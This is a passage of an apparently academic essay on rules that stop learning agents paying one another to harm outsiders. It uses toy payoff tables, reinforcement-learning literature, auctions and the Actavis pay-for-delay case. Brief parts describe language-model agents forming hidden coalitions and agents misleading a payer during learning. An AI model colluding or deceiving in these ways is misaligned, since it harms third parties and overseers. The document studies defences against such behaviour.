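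The Cleanup runs in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* contain a real case of delayed loss. Players could zap a neighbour and freeze it for several steps, so the victim lost the apples it would have collected during the freeze. The two victims' mean score fell from 5.54 before the collusion to 0.32 after it in one condition, and from 6.19 to 0.06 in another. The colluders' scores did not rise significantly in either condition. These agents did not pay one another, but the result is a reason to measure the outsider's loss directly, since a designer who watched for suspicious profits would have found none.

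Researchers have already used others' long-run payoffs to restrain an agent's own actions. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposed that a learning agent should consider its effect on the wellbeing and agency of others. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), one version of the method lowers an agent's reward when the agent reduces the expected future return of others, but does not raise the reward when that return goes up. The payment rule has the same asymmetry, since it stops A from paying for harm to C but does not require A to benefit C.

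### Two readings of "conditioned on harm"

The phrase "a payment conditioned on harm" can be read in two ways. The act-based reading, which the formal rule above uses, covers any extra payment for an action that harms an outsider, whatever the payer's reason for wanting that action. The loss-based reading covers only payments that vary with the outsider's loss when everything else is equal. For example, if two actions differed only in their effect on C, a payer would break a loss-based rule by paying more for the one that harmed C more.

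Adding a fourth action to the river game shows how much the readings differ. Suppose B can also build a fence that gives A the same benefit as blocking but leaves C its usual share.

| B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Block | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Fence | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

A may offer B slightly more than 1 for either fencing or blocking, without caring what happens to C. The payment is the same whether C gets 2 or 0, so it satisfies the loss-based rule. But B earns the same from both actions and has no reason to avoid blocking. If B does each half of the time, A's payments reward the blocking that lowers C's average from 2 to 1.

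A learned incentive function could easily end up in this position. If B starts by choosing each of the four actions equally often, A's average payoff is 4. Under the simplified LIO update used earlier, the payments for fencing and blocking both start to grow in proportion to 5 − 4 = 1, while the payment for cleaning does not change. The function therefore rewards blocking, which harms C, as much as fencing. An act-based rule stops only the payment for blocking. A can then pay for fencing instead without lowering its own payoff, and C keeps its 2.

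The loss-based rule also requires outcomes that differ in the outsider's loss with everything else equal, and some games where outsiders lose most have no such outcomes. In the Gifting game, the three players' payoffs always add up to 1, so any two outcomes that are equally good for both allies are equally good for the third player. The same is largely true of a second-price auction as long as the highest-value bidder keeps winning, because whatever the bidder saves, the seller loses.

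A loss-based rule would catch spiteful payments, such as one that was higher for blocking than for fencing. It may also help show what a payer wants. The act-based rule is better for protecting outsiders, and the rest of the argument uses it.

### What the ban achieves

In the original game with three actions, A pays B to block. If the rule forbids that payment, A does best by paying for cleaning, which leaves it with just under 3, compared with 2 if it pays nothing. Compared with the blocking outcome, the total payoff rises from 6 to 9 and C's rises from 0 to 4, while A's falls by about 1. The strongest argument for the ban is that it removes the harmful payment while leaving A able and motivated to make the one that helps everyone.

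In a game with one decision, the rule also guarantees that B never strictly prefers an action that harms the outsider, C. Let a₀ be what B does when nobody pays it, so B's own payoff from a₀ is at least as high as from any other action. The rule makes the payment for any action that harms C no higher than the payment for a₀, so B's total from the harmful action can't exceed its total from a₀. The result also holds with several payers, since their payments to B add up. If B loses something by choosing the harmful action, as it does by blocking, a no-regret learner will take that action in a vanishing share of rounds.

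The guarantee depends on a correct estimate of C's payoff, and it covers only one recipient making one decision. Two recipients might each take an action that is harmless alone but harmful in combination. The guarantee also ensures only that C gets at least its baseline payoff. In the game with the fence, A pays for the fence, and the total payoff is 8 instead of the 9 that cleaning would bring.

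The ban also doesn't always raise the total. If blocking were worth 10 to A instead of 5, the total with blocking would be 11, and the ban would reduce it to 9. The case for the rule in such a game has to be that A may not pay for a gain that harms C.

The results are less clear-cut in the auctions that Kolumbus and colleagues study. In the first-price auction, if the rule barred the top bidder from paying a rival to bid zero, and bids returned to the levels where they settle without payments, the seller would recover its lost revenue and the item would again go to the bidder who values it most.

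In the second-price auction, the rule would bar the tiny reward for bidding zero. It would still allow the top bidder's pledge to pay heavily if its own agent bid anything other than its true value, because that payment does not depend on what the recipients do. With that pledge in place, a rival's payoff is zero from any losing bid, so the rivals would have no more reason to bid 0.5 than to bid zero. The ban therefore might not restore the seller's revenue.

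### Three places to apply the rule

A designer can apply the rule to the form of the incentive function, to the channel that carries the payments, or to the payer's training.

A designer could build the ban into the form of the incentive function. The last layer of LIO's incentive functions already caps payments. Another layer could cap the payment for any action that harms the outsider at the payment for the reference action. The payer could then learn any incentive function except a forbidden one. The designer would need to control the payer's code and be able to tell which actions are harmful in every situation the agents might reach.

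The task is easier if payers have to publish what they will pay for each action. *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) analyses a payer that publicly offers a menu of actions, each with its own transfer. The recipient then meets an outsider whom the payer can't influence with incentives. Every menu must include a null plan, under which the recipient takes its outside option and receives no transfer. The paper studies how the payer can benefit itself, but a designer could use the same format, compare each option with the null plan and remove the forbidden ones. Long games with many situations would need a very long menu.

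A platform that carries the payments can cancel them during play. When B acts, the platform compares A's payment with what A's function would have paid for the reference action. This comparison requires a counterfactual query, which raises its own difficulties. The platform also estimates whether B's action made C worse off. If A's payment exceeds the reference payment and the action appears to have harmed C, B receives only the reference payment. The platform doesn't need to control how A learns, and it has to judge only the situations that actually arise.

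*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes comparable tools against collusion, including overseers that can intervene during play and audits that replay episodes under changed conditions. In a simulator, a designer could restart the game from the same situation, make B idle, and see how C fares. A live market can't be rerun, so the designer has to use a model to estimate how C would have fared.

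Cancellation should also affect what a LIO payer learns. A cancelled payment never reaches the recipient's total reward, so changing it cannot change the recipient's next learning step. That leaves only LIO's small penalty for paying, which should teach the payer to offer less. In the decentralized version, however, the payer learns from a model of how the recipient would update. If that model leaves out the cancellations, the payer could keep offering payments that never arrive. Both predictions follow from the algorithm, but nobody has tested them.

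*Training.* The designer can instead subtract a penalty from the objective that trains the incentive function:

λ · [p(s, a) − p(s, a₀)]₊ · [Q(s, a₀) − Q(s, a)]₊

The brackets with a plus sign mean "this amount if it is positive, and zero otherwise", and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless A pays extra for a harmful action, and it grows with both the extra payment and C's loss. The designer needs estimates of C's payoff only during training. An error in one estimate shifts the penalty a little instead of blocking a legitimate payment. But the designer must control the payer's training and choose λ, and a payer may still gain more from some harm than it loses to the penalty.

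| Where the rule applies | What the designer must control | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the incentive function | The payer's code, or the format of its offers | The effect on the outsider of every action in every situation, before play |
| Payment channel | The channel | The payment for the reference action, and the effect on the outsider in situations that arise |
| Training | The payer's training objective | The same payments and effects during training, and a suitable penalty weight |

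All three depend on Q, the outsider's long-run payoff. When a designer can observe C's rewards, standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate Q, though poorly for actions that B rarely takes. When C is a person or a company, the designer may not know what C values. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* deals with this by giving the agent a set of possible value functions for the others, with a probability for each. The agent can use the average or the worst case. The worst case would protect C better but would bar more payments that do C no harm.

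No published experiment appears to have trained agents that pay one another under any form of this rule. The nearest results come from experiments in which the designer penalizes or rewards the agents' actions. Idowu and colleagues describe a study by Chica and colleagues (2024) of pricing agents on competing platforms, in which a platform was penalized whenever it charged more than the market average. As the penalty grew, measured collusion fell sharply, approaching zero. A price above the average is easy to observe, whereas the payment rule requires an estimate of what would otherwise have happened to a third party.

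In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) built an outside planner that gives learners extra rewards and punishments based on their actions and its predictions of how they would learn. With the planner, learners learned to cooperate in simple games where they would usually have defected without it. In some games, cooperation lasted after the planner was switched off. Other games needed continued intervention, though less over time. The river game would probably need continued enforcement, because without the rule, blocking is A's most profitable purchase.

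Penalties based on future losses can also have side effects. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* warns that an agent may prolong an episode to avoid or delay its penalty. A designer who calculated the outsider's loss at the end of the game would have to watch for the same behavior.

### Payments to stay out of a market

Courts have judged payments with this structure between companies, and one of the best-known cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). Solvay Pharmaceuticals held a patent on its brand-name drug AndroGel. Two other companies, Actavis and Paddock, applied to sell cheaper generic versions, claiming the patent was invalid and their products did not infringe it. A third, Par, shared Paddock's legal costs in return for part of any profits. Solvay sued Actavis and Paddock for patent infringement.

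The companies settled in 2006. Actavis agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 31, 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to urologists. The others made roughly similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay Paddock $12 million, Par $60 million, and Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years. The companies said these payments were for services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, alleged that the services had little value and that Solvay was really paying its rivals not to compete.

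The Court gave the example of a patent that brings in an extra $50 million a year and has ten years left. If the challengers win in court, the owner loses $500 million, most of which goes to consumers through lower prices. If the owner pays the challengers to stay away, prices stay high and the companies split the $500 million. Solvay was therefore in A's position, the generic companies were in B's, and consumers, the outsiders, were in C's.

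A lower court had dismissed the case because it considered such a settlement immune from antitrust challenge as long as it kept competitors out no more than the patent itself could. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to three and let the FTC's case proceed. But it rejected the FTC's proposal to presume that these payments were unlawful and make the companies justify them. It told courts to apply the "rule of reason" instead, under which the FTC must prove in each case that the payment harms competition and the companies can offer a justification.

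The Court reserved presumptions of illegality for arrangements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. These payments didn't qualify, because their effect depended on their size, how they compared with the payer's expected legal costs, whether they covered other services, and whether there was any other convincing explanation. Solvay might have been paying a fair price for marketing, or roughly what it would save in legal fees. Companies could still settle without such a payment, for example by letting the generic enter the market earlier.

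The Court allowed judges to treat a large, unexplained payment as evidence that the patent's owner doubts it would survive in court, which avoids a full trial of the patent in every case. Chief Justice Roberts objected in his dissent that an owner could be 95% sure its patent was valid and still pay heavily to avoid the remaining risk. He also disputed the baseline for measuring harm, arguing that if the patent was valid, consumers had no claim to lower prices.

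The shortcut of judging harm by the size of the payment works badly for learning agents. A generic drug company gives up large profits by staying out of the market, so buying it off takes a large payment. In the river game, blocking and cleaning cost A the same, so a designer can't infer C's loss from the size of the payment. A tiny payment can also do great damage, as in the second-price auction, so the designer has to estimate the outsider's loss directly.

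### Disputes at the margin

A rule that forbids only some payments can lead to disputes about which ones it covers. Roberts thought the rule of reason would be unworkable and wished "good luck to the district courts" that had to apply it. Later cases partly confirmed his worry. *Why a 'Large and Unjustified' Payment Threshold is Not Consistent with Actavis* criticizes lower courts for treating the Supreme Court's words as an extra requirement. One district court would not consider the rule of reason until it had analyzed whether a payment was "large and unjustified".

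Idowu and colleagues describe a similar problem for software agents. The line between harmful collusion and useful coordination depends on the setting, and current detection methods have trouble drawing it. Overly aggressive penalties may make agents so cautious that they stop cooperating in legitimate ways. In the river game, A would then make no payments at all, and everyone would lose the benefit of a clean river.

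A flat ban would replace these arguments with arguments about what counts as a payment. Solvay's deal included marketing work, and Roberts pointed out that a licence or an earlier entry date is also something of value. But a payment at least gives a regulator a definite act to examine. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) found that pricing agents reached collusive prices without necessarily communicating. It explains that European competition law is generally neutral towards such an outcome unless someone can show coordination. A recorded transfer from one agent to another, tied to a particular action, is much easier to identify than coordination inferred from prices.

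If the outsider's estimated loss is close to zero and the estimate is roughly right, wrongly allowing or forbidding the payment should also matter little. The designer can therefore ignore losses below a small threshold and concentrate on clear cases, such as blocking. But the threshold would have to apply to the outsider's total loss over many payments. Otherwise, an agent that trades thousands of times a day could keep the loss from each payment just under the threshold and still do the same outsider a great deal of harm.

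## Closing the channel, asking outsiders' consent, or making payers compensate them

A designer who bans only payments that reward harm must estimate how each payment affects outsiders. The designer can avoid some of that work by banning all payments between agents, giving outsiders a veto, or allowing harmful payments if the payer compensates outsiders for their losses.

### No payments between agents

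The simplest rule is to ban all transfers of reward between agents. A platform can enforce this by monitoring for transfers, without needing a baseline, an estimate of the outsider's payoff or access to anyone's incentive function. It has to keep monitoring because users often gain by being the first to pay, as Kolumbus and colleagues proved.

Under this rule, B idles in the river game and everyone gets 2. The total is 6, the same as with unrestricted payments, where A pays B to block, but C gets 2 more. The rule also removes the top bidder's pledge in the second-price auction, which the selective ban allows.

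Banning some kinds of payment would lose little. In gifting, for example, agents can hand over reward at any step but can't commit to it in advance. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) cites a proof that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. In its experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup, agents that could give gifts and agents that couldn't reached similarly poor outcomes.

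Payments that an agent commits to in advance are worth more. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, study two learners, one of which (the upstream player) affects the other's payoff. Their example is a firm whose pollution lowers the output of another firm downstream. Suppose the upstream player has a single favourite action and the pair would do best if it took a different one. If it is a no-regret learner and nobody can pay it, the pair's total loss keeps growing with the number of rounds, T:

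loss ≥ D · (T − R/d)

Here R is the upstream player's regret, and d is what it gives up per round by taking its second-best action. D is what the pair loses per round when the upstream player takes its favourite action. In the river game, B is the upstream player, and A and C together can be treated as the downstream one. B gives up 1 by not idling, and the group loses 3 when B idles instead of cleaning. If B's regret over 10,000 rounds is 200, B idles in at least 9,800 of them, so the group loses at least 29,400 points under the rule.

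A designer can recover some of it by paying the agents directly. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) add an outside principal that learns what to pay for, to raise the agents' total reward while paying as little as possible. They tested it on the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid and each earns five times as much from a coin of its own colour. A simpler, hand-written payment scheme that spent the same amount achieved a significantly lower total reward.

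In the river game, such a principal would pay B just over 1 to clean. A and C would get 4 each, and the total minus the principal's payment would be 9. But somebody has to fund the principal, and it has to know what every player wants. Also, a principal that maximizes the total will protect C only when harming C lowers the total, so if blocking were worth 10 to A, it would pay B to block.

### A veto for every agent

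Christoffersen and colleagues propose formal contracting, which lets agents pay each other only if everyone agrees. It adds two steps before the game begins.

One agent proposes a contract that sets a transfer for every combination of situation and joint action, and can include a single payment on signing. The transfers always add up to zero, so the contract moves reward between agents without creating any. Every agent then accepts or rejects the contract. If all accept, each agent's reward at every step is its reward from the game plus or minus the contract's transfer. If any agent rejects it, they all play the original game with no transfers.

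The contract lets an agent take any action and accept the payment or fine that follows, so nobody can break it. The contracts that Hughes and colleagues used in the Gifting game instead blocked every action except the agreed one. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that no selfish agent would sign such a contract to clean the river in Cleanup, because cleaning earns it nothing. A selfish agent might well accept a payment for each piece of waste it removes, however.

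Suppose a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier makes any defector pay the other player 1.5. A lone defector then loses 1.5 instead of nothing, and the cooperator loses 1.5 instead of 3. If both defect, the payments cancel. Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. Both players accept the contract because they each lose 1 with it and 2 without it.

### Why the proposer chooses the best outcome for everyone

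Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can write detailed enough contracts with large enough transfers, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own policy in any situation, including situations that never come up. This excludes empty threats, such as threatening never to clean, even for good pay. The theorem assumes every agent can see the full state of the game.

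Let W be the highest total the agents could reach, and let Vⱼ be what agent j would get if someone vetoed the contract. The proposer can never get more than

W − Σ over other agents j of Vⱼ

because there would be too little left to give every other agent its Vⱼ, and whoever fell short would use its veto.

The proposer can reach this limit by writing a contract around the best joint plan. Any agent that departs from the plan pays a fine equal to the most it could earn in the whole game, so nobody departs. The signing payments then bring each of the other agents to exactly its Vⱼ, taking any excess the plan gives it or making up any shortfall. A contract that led to a total below W would leave either the proposer below its limit or another agent below its Vⱼ. The proposer's most profitable contract therefore maximizes the total.

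In any equilibrium, the other agents must accept the offer, even though they are now indifferent between accepting and rejecting it. If they rejected it, the proposer could get them to accept by offering each a tiny amount more. A smaller increase would always be better for the proposer, so it would have no best offer, and rejection can't be part of an equilibrium.

In the river game, B and C each get 2 if someone vetoes the contract, so A can get at most 9 − 4 = 5. A gets 5 by proposing that B clean for a payment of 1 and that C pay A 2 on signing. If A proposed blocking instead, it would have to pay B 1 and also pay C 2 to prevent a veto, leaving A with only 2.

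The veto makes A count C's payoff as well as its own and B's, so in some games it leads to a higher total payoff than the selective ban. When B can also build a fence, A still proposes cleaning because it can charge C for the benefit. The total is then 9, compared with 8 under the selective ban. If blocking were worth 10 to A, A would pay B 1 and C 2 and keep 7. The total would be 11, compared with 9 under the selective ban.

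### How learning agents used contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested formal contracting on five games, each with two, four and eight agents. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Cleanup, a public-goods game, Harvest and Emergency Merge. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, so agents do badly if they strip a patch bare. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance that loses 100 points per step is stuck behind cars that lose 1 point per step. The team wrote the form of each contract by hand and let the agents choose one number in it, such as the payment for each piece of waste removed.

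Standard training worked in the simple games but fell short in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them. The team therefore split the training into two stages. The agents first played under randomly drawn contracts and learned what each contract was worth to them. The team then froze that part of the agents' behaviour while the agents learned which contracts to propose and accept.

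In Cleanup, Harvest and Emergency Merge, this method almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, and often much better. It also beat gifting and separate selfish training. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best. The agents there had enough room that they hardly got in each other's way.

These experiments date from 2023 and used small networks with simplified observations. They are better evidence about cooperation than about protecting outsiders, because the team designed every available contract to help the group. The veto was also incomplete during training, when the team counted the votes of only two randomly chosen non-proposing agents each time, to help the agents explore more contracts. With eight agents, a contract's only victim among the seven non-proposers would have had no vote on it about five times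 in seven.

### The limits of consent

C ends the river game with 2, which is what it would get without any payments. A takes the whole gain of 3 because it makes the only proposal. If C made the proposal instead, C would end with 5 and A with 2. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that a designer who cares about fairness could limit the transfers, though this might reduce the total. If C never had to pay, A would still propose cleaning in the basic river game, since that leaves A with 3, and C would keep its 4. In the game with the fence, A would propose the fence, and the total would fall from 9 to 8.

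The theorem can fail when several agents make proposals. In one example from the paper, two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. The first proposes the contracts until a round in which it cooperates and the second defects. After that, the second proposes them. In one equilibrium, they agree to play that outcome, and together they lose 3 per round instead of 2. An agent may favour a contract that lowers their combined payoff because of the bargaining position it brings later.

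How well the veto protects C also depends on C's fallback, which is what C gets after using it. In the model, a veto means no contract, and C gets 2. If A could respond to the veto by making a private deal with B to block, C's fallback would drop to 0. A could then charge C 4 for a clean river and end with 7. A platform that gives outsiders a veto therefore also has to prevent payments outside the contract.

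Giving only the recipient a right to refuse would not help C, because B would accept the payment. It may not even help the two parties to a deal. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, gives a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 4 and −1 when only one defects. A player who expects 2 or less from mutual cooperation can refuse all payments, offer the other 1.5 to cooperate, and then defect, ending with 2.5. The players can't both get more than 2 from cooperating, so at least one of them always has a reason to do this. Yamada shows that efficient play becomes possible if every payment lapses unless all the players accept all the transfers. Efficient play is one equilibrium under this rule, but there may be others. Christoffersen and colleagues' stronger result requires a single proposer.

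A bigger problem is that many outsiders aren't agents in the game. If only the bidders in a second-price auction can vote on contracts, the theorem applies to the bidders alone. Their combined payoff is highest when the bidder with the highest value wins at a price of zero, so a vote among them would make it easier to collude, and every subgame-perfect equilibrium would leave the seller with nothing.

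The designer could add a program that votes on the seller's behalf and rejects any contract that leaves the seller below the baseline. The program would need much the same estimates as the selective ban, but it could also approve a harmful contract if the seller were adequately compensated.

Large groups would find it hard to agree. If 20 agents each rejected a harmless contract by mistake 5% of the time, it would pass only about 36% of the time.

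### A mediator that acts for willing agents

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a form of consent without payments. Each agent chooses an action and decides whether to delegate it to the mediator. The mediator calculates everyone's payoffs from the chosen actions, then looks for actions for the delegating agents that give them the highest combined payoff without making any of them worse off. It leaves the other agents' actions unchanged.

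Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If both choose to defect but delegate that action to a mediator, the mediator has them both cooperate, so each gets 2 instead of 1. Delegating an action is never worse than taking it alone when there are only two players, but not delegating can be better when there are three or more.

The mediator guarantees nothing to agents that don't delegate. If A and B delegate in the river game and C doesn't, C happens to be safe, because cleaning and blocking would each leave B with 1 instead of 2, so the mediator can't choose either. But if B lost nothing by blocking the way, the mediator would have B do it, because A would gain 3 and the mediator would ignore C's loss of 2.

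McAleer and colleagues leave payments between delegating agents to future work. If the mediator could use a payment from A to cover B's loss, it would choose blocking in the original river game as well, because blocking gives A and B their highest combined payoff. C could prevent this by delegating too, but it would be joining only to avoid harm. The mediator would then have to leave C with at least 2 and would choose cleaning.

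A designer could extend the guarantee to every agent with a small change to the mediator's constraints. McAleer and colleagues did not test this, and we can learn little from their experiments about harm to agents that stay out. In one experiment, diners book restaurant tables and can let the mediator move them. It moves them only to seats that are still free, so it can't crowd out anyone who made their own booking. Their version of Cleanup had two agents, and the mediator stepped in only if both delegated, so no agent was outside when it acted.

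The restaurant game provides an argument for consent. The platform estimated diners' tastes from Yelp reviews. When its estimates were exact, the mediator did nearly as well as a central planner who assigned everyone a table. When the diners also had strong tastes that the platform couldn't see, the mediator did much better than the planner, who often sent people to restaurants they didn't want. Agents that can say no limit the damage when a designer misjudges what they value. The selective ban lacks this protection, because the designer alone decides what counts as a loss for C.

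### Compensation

Suppose A may pay B to block but must also compensate C for its loss of 2. Blocking then leaves A with 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. Paying for cleaning leaves A with just under 3, so A pays for cleaning and C gets 4.

The same rule would make the auction deals unprofitable. When the top bidder in the second-price auction gets its rival to bid zero, it saves 0.5 and would owe the seller 0.5. In the first-price auction, the seller loses more than the two bidders together gain, so the bidders could not compensate the seller and still profit.

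Compensation requires more precise information than the selective ban, because the designer needs to know how much C loses, not just whether it loses. The river game leaves some room for error, since A prefers cleaning as long as it would owe C more than 1 for blocking. If the designer estimated C's loss at less than 1, A would go back to blocking and C would bear the uncompensated part of its loss.

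If C's loss of 2 were overestimated as 3 and A had to pay that amount, C would gain 1 overall each time B blocked its way. A learning agent in C's position might then learn to get in the way on purpose. Even if the estimate were exact, C would have no reason to avoid a loss that A always compensated in full.

### Letting the outsider bid

C could also protect itself by making its own offers to B. C gets 4 if B cleans and nothing if B blocks, so it would pay up to 4 to have B clean. A gets 5 if B blocks and 4 if C pays B to clean, so blocking is worth only 1 more to A. C can therefore get B to clean by offering just over 1. A then gets 4 without paying, B gets just over 2, and C keeps just under 3.

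C benefits in this case because cleaning creates something new for it. Now suppose that B can't clean, and that blocking is worth 4.5 to A. A would pay up to 2.5 to have B block instead of idling. B gives up 1 by blocking, so if A bids its full 2.5, C must offer B just over 1.5 to idle. B then ends with more than 3.5, and C with less than 0.5, compared with the 2 C would have had without any payments.

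C now has to pay B not to harm it, but only because A is willing to pay B for the harm. B never blocks anyone and the total stays at 6, so a designer who watched only for harmful actions or a falling total would miss this. The selective ban would prevent it by barring A's offer.

It can be acceptable for the party facing a loss to pay. In Emergency Merge, the cars lose time by staying behind the ambulance, and the ambulance pays them to do so. But when two sides are competing for the same money, their rival payments mostly enrich the recipient. In the second-price auction, the top bidder and the seller would each pay the other bidder up to 0.5 for the bid they want, so the other bidder could end up with most of the 0.5.

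The table shows each remedy's outcome in three versions of the river game. C's payoff includes anything it pays or receives. The figures are calculated from invented payoffs that everyone is assumed to know.

| Remedy | Original game | With the fence | Blocking worth 10 to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Block: C 0, total 6 | Fence or block: C 2 or 0, total 8 or 6 | Block: C 0, total 11 |
| No payments | Idle: C 2, total 6 | Idle: C 2, total 6 | Idle: C 2, total 6 |
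| Only a principal pays, to maximize the total | Clean: C 4, total 9 | Clean: C 4, total 9 | Block: C 0, total 11 |
| Selective ban | Clean: C 4, total 9 | Fence: C 2, total 8 | Clean: C 4, total 9 |
| Compensation | Clean: C 4, total 9 | Fence: C 2, total 8 | Block: C 2, total 11 |
| Veto, A proposes | Clean: C 2, total 9 | Clean: C 2, total 9 | Block: C 2, total 11 |
| C can bid | Clean: C just under 3, total 9 | Clean: C just under 3, total 9 | Block: C 0, total 11 |

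Only the veto reaches the highest total in all three games without ever leaving C below 2, but it never gives C more than 2. Compensation makes A count any harm to C but gives A no reward for helping C, so A buys the fence instead of cleaning. Bidding does not help C when A can afford to pay more than C. In the last game, C would offer B up to 4 to clean, and A would outbid C.

### Who holds the right, and how learners find the price

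Compensation and bidding differ in who starts with the right to decide. Under compensation, C has a right to reach the field and A must pay to block it, while under bidding, A and B are free to block and C must pay to stop them. According to *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020), part of Coase's argument is that bargaining leads to the same efficient outcome whoever starts with the right. This claim depends on agents acting rationally and behaving the same way whether or not they have the right. C's payoff can still differ a great deal. In the game without cleaning, B idles under either rule, but C gets 2 if A would have to compensate it and less than 0.5 if C has to bid.

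Scheid and colleagues show that two learners can reach the efficient outcome without knowing each other's payoffs. In their main version, the downstream player pays the upstream player to change its behaviour. To get a particular action, it must pay at least the difference between what the upstream player gets from its favourite action and what it gets from that one. In the river game, the minimum payment for cleaning is 1.

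The payer finds this price by repeatedly halving a range. It might offer B 0.5 to clean, see over many rounds that B mostly idles, and then try 0.75. Once it has a price for every action, it uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find which action is worth the most to it after paying. Scheid and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best total shrinks to zero if the upstream player is a suitable no-regret learner. In a simulation of two firms over 5 million rounds, the upstream firm moved to the output level that was best for both.

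Learning the price can take a long time. In a game with three actions and a million rounds, the search alone would take about 474,000 rounds under the settings behind one of the main guarantees. If the payer is the one being harmed, much of the harm may continue while it searches.

In an appendix, Scheid and colleagues instead give the downstream player the right to decide what the upstream player does, so the upstream player has to pay to change that decision. They argue that the same analysis applies, which suggests that learners could also reach an efficient outcome under a compensation rule. They also cite a study in which bargaining between people did not produce the predicted outcome, even though Danish waterworks could pay farmers to pollute less. According to the study, this happened because the theorem's assumptions, including perfect information and no bargaining costs, did not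 hold.

Their model has only two players, so it cannot represent A paying B at C's expense. They leave larger games as an open question. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, extends the approach to games in which actions change later situations, again with one payer and one recipient. Helou also describes later work by Scheid and colleagues on players arranged in a tree-like network, where payments between neighbours can steer everyone to the best joint outcome. But that outcome can still be bad for one of the players, as it is for C when blocking is worth 10 to A.

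Helou's review also covers research on agents that mislead a payer while it is still learning. In the river game, B could keep idling when C offers more than 1, so that C overestimates the cost of cleaning. Under a compensation rule, C would have a similar reason to exaggerate its loss.

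## What counts as harm to an outsider

The selective ban, the veto and compensation all depend on a baseline, the outcome against which a designer measures the outsider's loss. The ban compares B's action with a reference action. Compensation requires an estimate of what C would otherwise have had. A veto protects C only against outcomes worse than its fallback, and whoever writes the rules sets that fallback by deciding what happens after a veto.

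So far the baseline has been play without payments, but there are at least three other candidates. One is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, which is what self-interested players would do if they met only once. Another is the joint outcome with the highest total payoff. A third is whatever C is entitled to by law, by custom or under the platform's rules.

### Four baselines in the river game

Blocking leaves C with nothing, so C loses 2 compared with idling and 4 compared with cleaning. The ban forbids A's payment under either baseline. Under compensation, C ends with 2 if the baseline is idling and 4 if it is cleaning. If blocking is worth 10 to A, A can pay C either amount, plus 1 to B, and still prefer blocking to cleaning.

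The baselines differ more when A pays B to do nothing. Suppose, again with invented payoffs, that B enjoys cleaning, while A sells its own apples and earns more when the river is dirty and apples are scarce.

| B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Without payments, B cleans. If A pays B just over 1 to idle, A's payoff after the payment rises from 4 to just under 5. C's payoff falls from 4 to 2, although B has done nothing to C.

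| Baseline | C's loss when A pays B to block (original game) | C's loss when A pays B to idle (new game) |
|---|---|---|
| Play without payments | 2 | 2 |
| One-shot Nash equilibrium | 2 | 2 |
| Best joint outcome | 4 | 2 |
| C is entitled to be left alone | 2 | 0 |
| C is entitled to a clean river | 4 | 2 |

A payment for the reference action can never break the rule, so a designer who had fixed idling as the reference action would also find no harm in the new game. The reference action therefore has to be what B would do without payment, which may change between situations.

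Consent depends on the baseline in the same way. If a veto means that B goes back to cleaning, C will want at least 2 before it agrees to let B idle. A gains only 2 from the idling and must pay 1 of that to B, so it has too little left for C and there is no deal. If the rules said that B idles after a veto, C would have no bargaining power.

Play without payments is the same as the one-shot equilibrium in both of these games, but the two can differ when agents meet repeatedly. Suppose B prefers idling in any single round and cleans only because C would otherwise freeze it for several rounds. In the one-shot equilibrium, B idles and C gets 2. If A then paid B to stop cleaning, C's drop from 4 to 2 would not count as harm measured against that equilibrium. In a social dilemma, where one-shot play goes badly for everyone, a payer could break up almost any cooperation among the others and leave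 them no worse off than in the one-shot equilibrium.

The best joint outcome is a suitable baseline for measuring harm when agents share a goal. *Colosseum* (2026) is a framework for auditing teams of language-model agents in which some members may form a coalition and pursue a goal of their own. It measures their collusion by regret, which here means how far the team falls short of the best it could have done by cooperating. The agents are supposed to serve the joint objective, so the shortfall is a reasonable measure of what they did wrong.

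Selfish agents have no such duty. In the original river game, C gets 2 if A pays B to carry apples, and 4 if B cleans. If harm is measured from the best joint outcome, carrying apples harms C, and the ban would stop A from hiring B for anything except cleaning. This baseline can also leave C with no protection. When blocking is worth 10 to A, the best joint outcome is for B to block. C's baseline is then 0, so paying B to block doesn't count as harming C.

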